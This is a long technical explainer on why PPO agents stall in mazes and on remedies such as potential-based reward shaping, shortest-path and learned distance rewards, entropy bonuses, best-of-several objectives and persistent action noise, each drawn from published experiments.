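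The *effective horizon* combines these two kinds of difficulty, the number of steps to look ahead and the number of random attempts to average over. Predictions of whether PPO would solve a task were correct 86% of the time when based on the effective horizon, compared with 63% to 75% for four older measures. Calculating it requires a full table of the task's states, so it is more useful for explaining failures in small mazes than for setting the length of a robot's training run.

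### Warning signs during training

The simplest evidence comes from counting which routes the agent still tries, which requires no extra experiments. If none of the last 1,000 episodes went through the opening, the agent's chance of going through it in a given episode is probably below 0.3%, and longer training is unlikely to help much.

Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes comparing the policy's average return with the best 5% of its episodes. A large gap suggests that the agent produces good experience but fails to learn from it, while a small gap suggests that it isn't producing any. In tests of PPO and deep Q-learning, the best experience was often two to three times better than the learned policy. Adding random network distillation as a novelty reward raised returns but also widened the gap.

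Berseth concludes that the larger problem is often learning from good experience rather than finding it. The two-route example suggests some caution, because the test would give different diagnoses at different stages of a single run whose failure has one cause. At the start of training, the best 5% of episodes average about −0.4 and the policy averages −4.36. This large gap would indicate a learning problem, but it exists because a few lucky attempts succeed and the agent isn't yet skilled enough to repeat them. Once the agent has settled at the wall, nearly all its recent episodes return −1 and the gap is close to zero, which would indicate an exploration problem.

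Another possible signal is how much the policy changes between checkpoints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses this measure to study agents that improve at first and then stagnate. An agent whose policy changes little may have finished learning or may be stuck, so this measure has to be read together with the return.

The cause of a stall can remain unclear even after the problem is solved. In a forum thread titled *Agent consistently stops improving at the same point*, a user describes a PPO agent that steers a spaceship and fires at five targets. Its return levelled off at about 30 after 200 of 1,000 training cycles, although the user could reliably score 50 by hand. The agent seemed to understand the task and to miss because its control was imprecise, so the user doubted that it was in a local optimum. The training loss contained infinite values,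 but they appeared only after the stall and so couldn't have caused it. Redesigning the network didn't fix the problem. The agent reached a reasonable success rate after the user made two changes: cutting the learning rate tenfold once the return had levelled off, and adding a bonus of 5 for hitting all the targets. The user reports only their combined effect, so it's unclear whether the agent needed smaller updates or a larger reward for finishing the task.

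The published results for Trott and colleagues' point maze rule out some explanations for why PPO gets stuck. The agent observes its coordinates, and PPO with Sibling Rivalry reached the goal in all five runs, so the agent has enough information and its policy can represent the route. Reaching the goal also earns the highest possible return. The remaining explanations are a local optimum, a plateau or too little training. Forcing the trained agent out of the top corridor and measuring its return would help distinguish them.

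## Can the reward be repaired?

The agent gets stuck at the wall because it receives less reward for a failed detour than for stopping there. A designer can change how distance enters the reward, so that distance guides the agent without changing which behaviour is best overall. The designer can also measure distance around walls instead of through them, and can combine the two repairs in one reward.

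### Paying for progress

The simplest way to guide the agent is to add a bonus for every step towards the goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows how this can fail. An agent moves along a row of states and receives −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, moving right and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1. With no discounting, the agent does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

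Such *reward cycles* also occur by accident. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures like this to the form of the bonus. Their remedy, *potential-based shaping*, gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

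$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In navigation the potential is usually minus the distance to the goal, so the agent gains by approaching and loses by retreating. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is set to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the episode started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

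The zero at the end is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent in front of the wall earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and we add shaping with minus the straight-line distance as the potential. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Episode | Final distance | Return without the zero at the end | Return with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at the wall | 1 m | +2 | +3 |
| Fails on the detour | 8 m | −5 | +3 |
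| Reaches the goal | 0 m | +4 | +4 |

The third column is the original distance reward (−1, −8 and +1) with 3 added to each entry, so the agent still needs about 95% accuracy at each choice before the detour has a higher expected return than the wall. Henaff and colleagues used a reward of this kind in their G-shaped maze. In the last column, the wall and the failed detour earn the same return. This removes the trap, but the return now differs only between success and failure, as it does with a sparse reward.

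### The slope doesn't change either

If shaping raises every policy's return by the same amount, it doesn't change the gradient of the return, so an agent that followed the exact policy gradient would learn the same way with or without shaping. Potential-based shaping can't remove a local optimum from the underlying reward or create a gradient where the return is flat.

Rewarding progress towards the goal can still affect PPO, because PPO relies on estimated advantages. These combine the next few rewards with the critic's predictions, and with common settings the weight on later rewards halves about every 11 steps. Suppose the critic starts by predicting zero everywhere, and the agent is three metres from the goal and moves 25 centimetres per step. A step towards the goal earns about +0.28 and a step away about −0.22, so the agent learns to approach the goal.

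Once the critic has learned to predict these bonuses, they no longer add to its prediction error. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic predicts the unshaped value minus the potential, the shaped and unshaped advantages are identical. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and its influence fades as the critic improves. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a similar result for methods that learn a value for each action. A learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include the potential.

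A straight-line potential is a bad first guess for the agent at the wall. It pushes the agent towards the wall early in training, and by the time the bonus fades, the agent may try other routes so rarely that it keeps going to the wall.

The ideal potential for reward shaping is each state's value under the best policy. The expected shaped reward is then zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other action, so the agent would not need to look ahead. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with PPO in a trading game whose exact solution is known. Across five pairs of runs that differed only in shaping, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14) and helped in three pairs. It also increased the spread of per-step rewards by about 75%. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, and the result may not carry over to navigation,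 but even a perfect potential didn't make PPO reliable in this game. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, although it was less sensitive to how heavily its terms were weighted.

### Straight line against shortest path

Ng and colleagues' experiments used grids without walls, where counting the rows and columns to the goal gives the length of the shortest path. Most later evidence for measuring distance around walls came from rewards that weren't exactly potential-based, so it mixed the effect of the distance measure with that of the reward's form. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to separate the two effects.

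They trained PPO on two small MiniGrid tasks. In both, the agent starts in one corner of a 9-by-9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A line with a single opening divides the grid. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells, so it often can't see the opening from the start.

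The agent earns between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on how quickly it gets there. The rewards differ only in what is added to this: nothing, shaping with the straight-line distance, shaping with the shortest-path distance, or one of three variants. Both distances are scaled so that the potential is −1 at the start. Each combination of task, view and reward had ten runs of three million steps, for a total of 160, and the researchers registered their main comparisons in advance.

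Their main measure is the area under the success curve. An agent that succeeded at every test from the beginning would score 1, and one that never learned would score 0.

| Task and view | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

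On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line potential with both views. It also beat the sparse reward, though with the larger view the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests). The straight-line potential did no better than no shaping. With the larger view, three of its ten runs never learned the task, compared with one for the sparse reward and none for the shortest-path potential.

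By the end of training, most failures in the lava task were timeouts. In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of the unshaped agents' episodes ended in lava, but by the end only about 2% did, while 22% ran out of time. In 88% of these timeouts, the agent never crossed the line. The agents had learned to avoid lava but not to find the gap. With the straight-line potential, 23% of all episodes at the end of training ran out of time on the near side of the line, compared with 6% with the shortest-path potential.

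The potentials could help little on the wall task because the sparse reward alone was nearly enough. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential measurably slowed learning.

These grids contain only a mild form of the trap. The start and the goal are in opposite corners with one line to cross, so every grid has a route that gets closer to the goal at every step. The agent has to turn back only if it overshoots the opening. In Trott and colleagues' mazes and in the G-maze, even the best route leads away from the goal for a while, so a straight-line potential would probably be a worse guide there than in these experiments.

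### What a loop is worth

In one of the variants, the agent received the straight-line progress bonus but no penalty for moving away:

$$F = \max\big(0,\ \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)$$

None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task.

The arithmetic explains why. The start is about 8.5 cells from the goal in a straight line, so a step directly towards the goal earns at most 1/8.5, or 0.118. To go back and forth between two neighbouring cells, the agent steps forward, turns twice, steps back and turns twice more. That takes six actions and earns the bonus once. Repeated forever, it is worth

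$$\frac{0.118}{1 - 0.99^6} \approx 2.0$$

after discounting. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets about 0.8 for arriving and 0.9 in bonuses along the way, or 1.7 in total. The loop pays better.

Before discounting, two-cell loops could earn at most 6.4 in bonuses over a full 324-step episode, but the trained agents earned between 11.0 and 11.5 in episodes that timed out. They must have found longer loops, which use a smaller share of actions for turning. If the bonuses came at an even rate, they were worth about 3.3 after discounting, roughly twice as much as reaching the goal. Looping was therefore the better policy under this reward, and better exploration would only have helped the agents find better loops.

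With potential-based shaping, an agent earns at most 0.06 for one lap of the six-action loop and at most 1 in total for repeating it forever. The agent also gets 1 in shaping rewards for going from the start to the goal by any route.

### Deaths and unexplained loops

The requirement of zero potential at the end had a side effect in the lava task. Lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps from a negative number to zero, and the agent gets a positive shaping reward for dying. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal earns about +0.5 for stepping into lava and about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping doesn't favour dying, because dying and reaching the goal bring the same total shaping reward and only the goal brings the task reward. But an untrained critic's value estimates don't yet reflect the reward the agent gives up by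 dying.

The death rates in the first 500,000 steps agree with this explanation:

| View | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7 | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| 5×5 | 19% | 58% | 43% |

The straight-line potential probably did worst because it also points across the lava. Another variant lowered the potential of cells next to lava, which made no detectable difference to learning.

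The other problem appeared in the wall task with the 5×5 view. In three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential, the agent never learned the task and went round in loops until time ran out. All ten runs with the sparse reward learned it.

The researchers suspected that the reward gave the agent a small bonus for waiting. An agent that stands still at the start has a potential of −1 before and after each step, so it earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over 324 steps. Discounting removes this advantage in theory, but in the failed runs, episodes that timed out earned more total reward (2.5 to 2.8) than an episode that reached the goal (2.1).

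To test this, they added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end, which turns the waiting bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the waiting bonus can't be the whole cause. They suggest that the critic may not be able to predict the shaping rewards from such a small view, or that the software's automatic rescaling of rewards interferes, but they tested neither explanation.

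They also expected shaping to help more when the agent sees less, but found no evidence of this. They note other limits on how widely the results apply. They used one set of PPO settings without tuning it for each reward, and the two tasks are small. They didn't compare the potentials with remedies that need no map, such as Sibling Rivalry. Because the shortest-path potential comes from a full map, the experiment can't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of the information in the map. One way to check would be to give the shortest-path distance directly to the critic.

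### Shortest-path rewards in buildings and forests

Measuring progress by shortest-path distance reduces the reward for walking up to the wall. If the opening in the running example is six metres to one side, the walkable route from the start to the goal is about 12.4 metres long. Walking up to the wall shortens the remaining route by only 0.3 metres, while walking to the opening shortens it by 6.3 metres. A detour that fails just beyond the opening now earns more reward than stopping at the wall, so the agent can learn the route piece by piece.

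The near-perfect indoor navigator of Wijmans and colleagues learned from a reward of this kind. At each step it received

$$r_t = -\Delta d_t - 0.01$$

where $\Delta d_t$ is the change in shortest-path distance, in metres. At the end of a successful episode it received up to 2.5 more, in proportion to how close its path came to the shortest one. This isn't exactly potential-based, because it leaves out the discount factor, so in principle a loop could pay. But the agent turns only 10 degrees at a time. Stepping 25 centimetres forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again takes 38 actions. After discounting, the loop gains about 0.04 from the distance term and loses about 0.32 to the cost of 0.01 per action.

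The policy was non-hierarchical, had a memory, and was trained in scans of hundreds of real buildings. It had a depth camera and knew its position and heading relative to the start. An agent trained without the camera could manage short trips, but on trips of 20 to 25 metres it scored about 0.3 for path efficiency, compared with 0.95 for the agent with the camera. The full agent was therefore doing more than heading towards the goal. But the researchers didn't compare its reward with one based on straight-line distance, and the varied starts and goals and the 2.5 billion training steps may have mattered as much as the distance measure.

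Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, did make that comparison, with PPO and a simulated drone. The reward was progress towards the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest path around obstacles. They tested each policy 400 times in eight cluttered scenes it hadn't seen in training:

| Target speed | Straight-line reward | Shortest-path reward |
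| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s | 52% | 62% |
| 5 m/s | 35% | 68% |
| 7 m/s | 21% | 56% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 44% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to local minima such as U-shaped obstacles. That may be only part of the explanation, because crashes also count as failures and should become more common with speed. The gap is smallest at the lowest speed, where a drone is most likely to fail by getting stuck. The table also doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. Adding a safety reward and a filter that corrects dangerous commands raised success to 89% at 3 m/s and 100% at 5 m/s.

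Singh and Makhabel placed ten waypoints by hand along the known route through their S-shaped maze, so they didn't have to calculate distances at all. They rewarded the walking robot's navigator for progress from each waypoint to the next. Completing the whole route earns 50 in progress rewards, and reaching the goal adds 100. The navigator also gets small rewards for moving forward and penalties for hitting walls and spinning.

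The bonus of 100 comes so late that discounting reduces it to about 3 at the start, while the progress rewards, spread evenly along the route, are worth about 14. Most of the early learning signal therefore came from the waypoints. However, the agent had to learn only one maze, for which someone had already worked out the route.

### Does the map give away the answer?

The obvious objection to these rewards is that calculating a shortest-path distance requires a map, and anyone with a map can find the route with a standard search algorithm. The reward also gives the agent information about the map. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control from images, trained a simulated ant with a shortest-path reward without showing it the layout, and notes that the agent "must learn the maze layout from the reward".

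How much this objection matters depends on what the training is for. In a single fixed maze, it is close to decisive. A shortest-path potential gives the agent the right direction at every square, so success shows that PPO can follow directions but is little evidence that it could have found the detour alone.

It matters much less for an agent that has to work in new places. Wijmans et al. and Zhang et al. used maps only in training, then tested the finished agents in new places, where a memorised route would have been useless. Simulators already contain the map, so using it to teach a skill that works without one seems reasonable. The approach fails when there is no map even for training, for example when a robot learns in a real building that nobody has scanned.

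One repair is to base the reward on a map the agent builds itself. In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone that maps its surroundings with a depth camera as it flies and calculates the shortest path on that map. The drone treats unseen areas as open, so the path at first runs straight through any wall it hasn't seen. When the camera reveals the wall, the estimated distance jumps. The penalty for that increase cancels the reward for the drone's apparent progress, so flying into a dead end and out again earns no net reward.

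After the same amount of training, the drone succeeded in 96% of test flights with this reward, compared with 60% for AirDreamer, an earlier agent rewarded for straight-line progress. The improvement isn't due to the reward alone, because the new agent's networks also receive the map as input, and the agent uses the map to practise on imagined flights. Both agents learn a predictive model of their surroundings, so the result doesn't directly apply to PPO.

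### Learning the distance from experience

An agent can also learn which places are close to each other by moving around. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, start with an agent that moves at random. They train a network $\phi$ to assign each state a list of coordinates so that states visited one after the other lie close together, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2\right]$$

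This alone would put every state at the same point, so another term keeps unrelated states apart. The agent never steps directly from one side of a wall to the other, so the two sides end up far apart in the new coordinates even when they are centimetres apart in the maze.

The task reward is half the negative distance to the goal in these coordinates and half the sparse reward. Wu and colleagues included the sparse part because the learned distance alone is too flat near the goal. In an empty room, every distance-based reward beat the sparse one. In a two-room grid and a harder maze, the learned distance did much better than both the straight-line and the sparse reward. It also did best in mazes where the agent was a simulated point or a four-legged ant. These agents used off-policy methods, so PPO might benefit less.

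The random agent has to visit places to learn their distances, and the theory assumes it can reach the whole maze. If it always starts in front of the wall and almost never gets through the opening by chance, it collects almost no information about the far side. Learning distances this way removes the need for a map but requires exploration, which is the problem the reward was meant to solve. Random movement may still be enough in a small maze, and the agent can reuse what it learns for any number of goals.

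Later methods improve the distance measure. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that distances in these coordinates don't always reflect how hard it is to get from one state to another, and that a corrected version worked significantly better as a reward. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a potential to estimate the number of steps to the goal as the agent learns to reach it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups such measures under the name *temporal distance*.

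A learned distance can still end up following the straight-line distance. *ChronoSRL* (2026) checked this by starting a simulated ant at every free cell of a difficult maze and comparing the learned distance to the goal with the number of steps the ant needed. On successful runs, the two had a rank correlation of 0.93. The training objective needed two extra terms for this, one for timing and one for keeping states apart. Without the second, the learned distance followed the straight-line distance. The agent doesn't act on the learned distance directly, so the result shows that such a distance can be learned, but not that it works as a reward.

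*Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes a more dramatic case with a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze. An agent that represented distances in flat space ran at the wall, vaulted over it, landed near the goal and fell. Another that used hyperbolic space, which has much more room for branching paths, walked round the corner and stood at the goal.

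The agent's own value estimates could also serve as the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports faster training across a suite of Atari games, but notes that the convergence proofs cover only agents that store values in a table. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite results by Adamczyk and colleagues in which the method helped in some environments and hurt in others. The method seems a poor remedy for an agent already stuck at the wall, because that agent has good estimates only for the states it visits, and these favour the wall.

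The potential can also come from outside the agent. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes it from a model trained on images and text, and refines the potential as the agent trains. According to the paper, the best policy stays the same even if the potential changes over time or is wrong. But a wrong potential can still mislead the agent early on, as the straight-line potential did in the lava task. And if the model locates the opening from a picture of the whole maze, the method still depends on a map.

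## Does more randomness in the actions help?

If the designer can't fix the reward, for example because there is no map, they can try to keep the agent heading for the opening even though heading for the wall earns more reward. The usual tool is the entropy bonus, whose weight $\tau$ sets how much return the agent gives up to keep its actions random.

For a choice between two options, the best compromise has a simple form. If one option's average return is lower by $\Delta$, the agent picks it with probability

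$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\tau}}$$

At the start of the two-route example, the wall returns −1 and setting out averages −7.72, so the gap is 6.72. A weight of 1 keeps the probability of setting out at about 0.1%, and a weight of 5 keeps it at about 21%. With the weight of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used for Atari games, the formula gives a probability of about $10^{-292}$. Only the ratio of the gap to the weight matters, so multiplying all the returns by ten means the weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect.

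A larger weight also makes the agent fail more often on the detour, because the bonus encourages randomness in the five choices there too. The table compares the untrained agent with one that has learned the exact value of each choice and balances return against entropy at every choice.

| Bonus weight | Sets out, untrained | Sets out, fully trained | Detours completed, fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
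| 1 | 0.1% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 68% | 94% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 45% | 71% |
| 5 | 21% | 29% | 27% |

With a weight of 5, the agent tries the detour often but fails too often for the detour to be worthwhile. Attempts still average −5.55 after training, so the wall remains the better choice. With a weight of 1, the fully trained agent does well, but it has to learn from about one attempt in 800 episodes, and at first only one attempt in 32 succeeds. A weight of 2 is a reasonable compromise here, although choosing it requires knowing what both routes return. Another option is to start with a large weight and reduce it during training.

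These figures count only the entropy bonus for the current choice, as PPO's usual objective does. Some methods add entropy to the reward, so the agent also counts the bonus it expects from later choices. Five choices between two equally likely actions on the detour add a bonus of 3.47 times the entropy weight. With a weight of 1, this raises the untrained agent's chance of starting the detour from 0.1% to 3.7%. But the agent may be able to collect as large a bonus by moving randomly at the wall until time runs out.

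No entropy bonus weight is large enough to help on a detour with 20 two-way choices. At most, the bonus makes the policy choose evenly between the two options each time, and such a policy completes the detour about once in a million tries.

### How entropy changes the objective

An entropy bonus can help even when the gradient is exact. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) used a five-by-five grid where the agent starts in one corner. Always going right leads to a small reward, and always going down leads to a larger one. They computed the gradient exactly to rule out sampling noise. Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of their random starting policies still converged to a suboptimal policy. With a bonus that shrank during training, none did.

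Researchers took a policy that had settled on the smaller reward and changed its parameters slightly in many random directions. None of these changes improved the return, but many improved the objective once it included entropy. The straight line in parameter space between this policy and one that reached the larger reward also passed through poor policies. The path was smoother when the same policies were made more random.

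This is encouraging for the agent at the wall, but the grid is a much easier problem because the larger reward is only four identical moves away. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also cautions that adding entropy doesn't generally make the objective concave unless its weight is unreasonably large. Local optima can therefore remain after the bonus is added, as the one at the wall does in the two-route example.

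Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots with REINFORCE, using Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation. On a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, the more random policies finished with two to eight times the average reward of policies with a standard deviation of 0.1. On the half-cheetah, randomness made little difference to the final reward. The three tasks have similar mechanics, so it would be hard to predict from the task alone whether more randomness will help.

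### When the bonus gets in the way

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* describes a PPO agent that sets the population size of a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and recombines many candidate solutions. Evaluating each candidate reduces the reward, so small populations look attractive at every step even when a larger one would finish sooner. Without a bonus, PPO soon settled on a poor policy. Bonus weights from 0.05 to 1 kept the policy changing, but its performance still fluctuated even when the researchers extended training from 500,000 steps to 2 million.

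In the same study, raising a deep Q-learning agent's share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% brought only slight improvements. Subtracting a constant from every reward worked much better. The agent's estimates for untried actions then start out too high compared with what it receives, so it keeps switching to actions it has tried less often, whereas random exploration picks actions regardless of how often they have been tried.

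Zhang, Chang and Gao found in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) that methods that maximise entropy can fail on control problems that other algorithms solve, because these problems need precise policies with little randomness. The detour also needs precision, since it is worth taking only if the agent makes each choice correctly about 95% of the time.

*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) multiplies the entropy by a measure of how far the policy is from choosing evenly, so that the bonus doesn't push the policy all the way to pure randomness. The product is zero both when the policy always picks the same action and when it picks all actions equally often, so the bonus favours policies in between. PPO with this bonus was less sensitive to its settings than PPO with ordinary entropy. Training an agent that needs 95% accuracy would still require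 lowering the bonus eventually.

### Scoring the best of several tries

In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) leave out the bonus. They score a policy by the best of $m$ actions drawn from it, rather than by its average result as in ordinary training.

Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the policy picks the better action with probability $p$. The best of $m$ tries is worth 1 unless every try misses, so the score is

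$$J_m(p) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

The best policy is still $p = 1$, but when $m > 1$ the slope, $m(1-p)^{m-1}$, shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, so the policy commits more slowly. At $p = 0.9$, the slope is 1 for a single try and 0.2 for two. $m$ doesn't have to be a whole number, so it can be finely adjusted.

If the agent is unsure which action is better, the best policy can be random. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the first of two actions is the good one and a 25% chance that the second is. If the agent has only one try, it should always pick the first action. If it has two tries, repeating an action gains nothing, and the best policy picks the first action 75% of the time on each try.

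Nishimori and colleagues built this objective into a version of PPO called RePPO. Its critic estimates the value of every action in a state. The advantage then depends on how much the action taken is expected to improve on the best of the other draws.

In the two-route example, with the action values held at −1 and −7.72, the score is $-1 - 6.72\,p^m$, where $p$ is now the chance of setting out on the detour. When $p$ is 1%, the slope pushing it down is 6.72 for ordinary training, 3.2 for $m = 1.2$ and 0.13 for $m = 2$. Raising $m$ slows the detour's decline but doesn't stop it, because the detour's average return is lower. RePPO's update uses the observed return of the action taken, so a detour that happens to go well earns extra credit, but in this example the credit is far too small to offset the decline at $m = 1.2$.

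Nishimori and colleagues tested RePPO on MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, with ten runs per game. RePPO performed best with $m$ between about 1.2 and 1.4, where it beat PPO with an entropy bonus and kept its policy more random. They then ran it for a billion steps on Craftax, an open-ended game that requires long-term planning. The policy of PPO without an entropy bonus became much less random within the first 10% of training, which they describe as premature exploitation.

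| Method on Craftax | Share of maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| PPO, no bonus | 9.3% |
| PPO, entropy bonus | 11.7% |
| RePPO, $m = 1.2$ | 11.9% |
| RePPO, $m = 1.4$ | 10.8% |

RePPO at its better setting performed about as well as PPO with an entropy bonus. On ten Atari games that earlier researchers had classed as hard to explore, the best values of $m$ were about 0.9 to 1.0, and PPO did better without an entropy bonus than with one. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that these games may need relatively little exploration.

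A 2022 version of the objective scored the best of several complete continuations of an episode, using a simulator that could return to an earlier state. This would make a bigger difference at the wall. Suppose the agent takes each route once in two complete tries. If the detour fails, the best result is still the wall's −1, and if it succeeds, the score is +1. The average is −0.94, slightly better than going to the wall twice. The untrained agent does best by setting out on the detour about 1% of the time with two tries and about 60% of the time with ten. Always going to the wall is then no longer a local optimum, even though the agent is no better at the detour.

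### The same narrowing in language models

Language models trained on problems with checkable answers also narrow in this way. Training can raise their accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, point out that GRPO gives every correct answer to a question the same credit, so a solution that appears ten times in a batch gets ten times the total credit of one that appears once. An entropy bonus doesn't correct this directly, because it also rewards variety among wrong answers. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes the usual bonus's small benefit here to the huge number of possible responses and the small share that are right. It proposes measuring entropy over a reduced set of tokens and adjusting the bonus's weight automatically.

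Jin and colleagues instead adjust the credit for each answer according to how unlikely the model found it. On questions the model usually gets wrong, unusual correct answers earn more credit and unusual wrong ones a smaller penalty. On questions it usually gets right, common correct answers earn less credit and common wrong ones a larger penalty. They trained three models and compared the share of problems solved at least once in 4 to 16 attempts, depending on the benchmark. For all three models, their method did better than both plain GRPO and GRPO with an entropy bonus. The entropy bonus kept the models highly random, but they solved fewer problems of the kinds used in training. At the largest numbers of attempts, one of the original models was still competitive with its trained versions, so the method reduces the narrowing but doesn't eliminate it.

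### Noise that persists over time

Nishimori and colleagues think RePPO mostly varied individual actions, with little sign of sustained exploration. This matters in a maze because random steps tend to cancel out. An agent that takes 100 one-unit steps, each in a new random direction, typically ends up about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it makes ten moves of ten units and typically ends up about $10\sqrt{10} \approx 32$ units away.

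Suppose the agent moves left or right along the wall in steps of 25 centimetres, and the opening is six metres to one side. If it picks a direction at random at every step, its typical distance from the start reaches six metres after about 576 steps. If it keeps each choice for ten steps, this takes about 58 steps. In both cases the agent is equally likely to go left or right at any given step, so the entropy of each choice is the same.

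In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) argue that this lack of persistence makes it hard for agents to escape local optima. They studied agents based on Q-learning, which normally follow their current best policy and take a single random action now and then. In an open grid where the best policy walked straight down, the agent rarely left a narrow band around that path, even when half its actions were random. They instead repeated each random action for a random number of steps, usually a few but occasionally many, which improved exploration across a large set of tasks.

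Persistence doesn't remove the trap in the two-route example. If all five correct choices are "left", an agent that picks a direction at random once and holds it completes half its detours instead of one in 32. That gives it 16 times as many successes to learn from, but attempting the detour still averages −3.5, below the −1 it gets at the wall. If the correct choices alternate between left and right, an agent that holds one direction never succeeds.

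### Persistent noise in PPO

PPO can't simply repeat random actions without accounting for them, because its updates rely on the probability the policy gave to each action. Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023), in *Colored Noise in PPO*, found a way to add persistence with very little change to the algorithm. A Gaussian policy samples its action as

$$a_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean action, $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation and $\varepsilon_t$ random noise. Normally each $\varepsilon_t$ is independent of the one before. Hollenstein and colleagues generate a whole sequence in which neighbouring values tend to be similar, while each value on its own still follows the same Gaussian distribution.

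The noise colour $\beta$ sets how long the similarity lasts. White noise ($\beta = 0$) has none, pink noise ($\beta = 1$) drifts slowly, and red noise ($\beta = 2$) drifts even more slowly. The name comes from the noise's spectrum, where power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $1/f^\beta$.

They ran 20,480 experiments on 16 tasks with eight noise colours. On average, $\beta = 0.5$ worked best. It was statistically indistinguishable from the best colour on 11 tasks, compared with eight for white noise and seven for pink. Six of the tasks were mazes, and the results there depended heavily on the robot's body:

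| Maze and robot | Best $\beta$ | White noise | $\beta = 0.5$ | Pink noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-shaped, point | 2 | Worse | Worse | No clear difference |
| Four rooms, point | 0.75 | Worse | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| U-shaped, ant | 0 | Best | No clear difference | Worse |
| Four rooms, ant | 0.2 | No clear difference | No clear difference | Worse |
| U-shaped, swimmer | 0 | Best | No clear difference | Worse |
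| Four rooms, swimmer | 0 | Best | No clear difference | Worse |

The likely reason is that persistent noise carries a point robot steadily across the maze, while an ant or a swimmer has to move its joints back and forth to travel, so pushing a joint in one direction for longer doesn't make it walk or swim. For such robots, the noise would have to persist in the direction of travel. A hierarchical agent can achieve this by keeping the same subgoal or skill for longer.

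Longer-lasting noise also makes each batch less representative of the policy, because one noise sequence can push the actions in the same direction for a long time. Averaging over more sequences reduces this bias. Consistent with this, Hollenstein and colleagues found that the best noise was more persistent when batches were larger, although batches of about 8,000 steps worked best overall.

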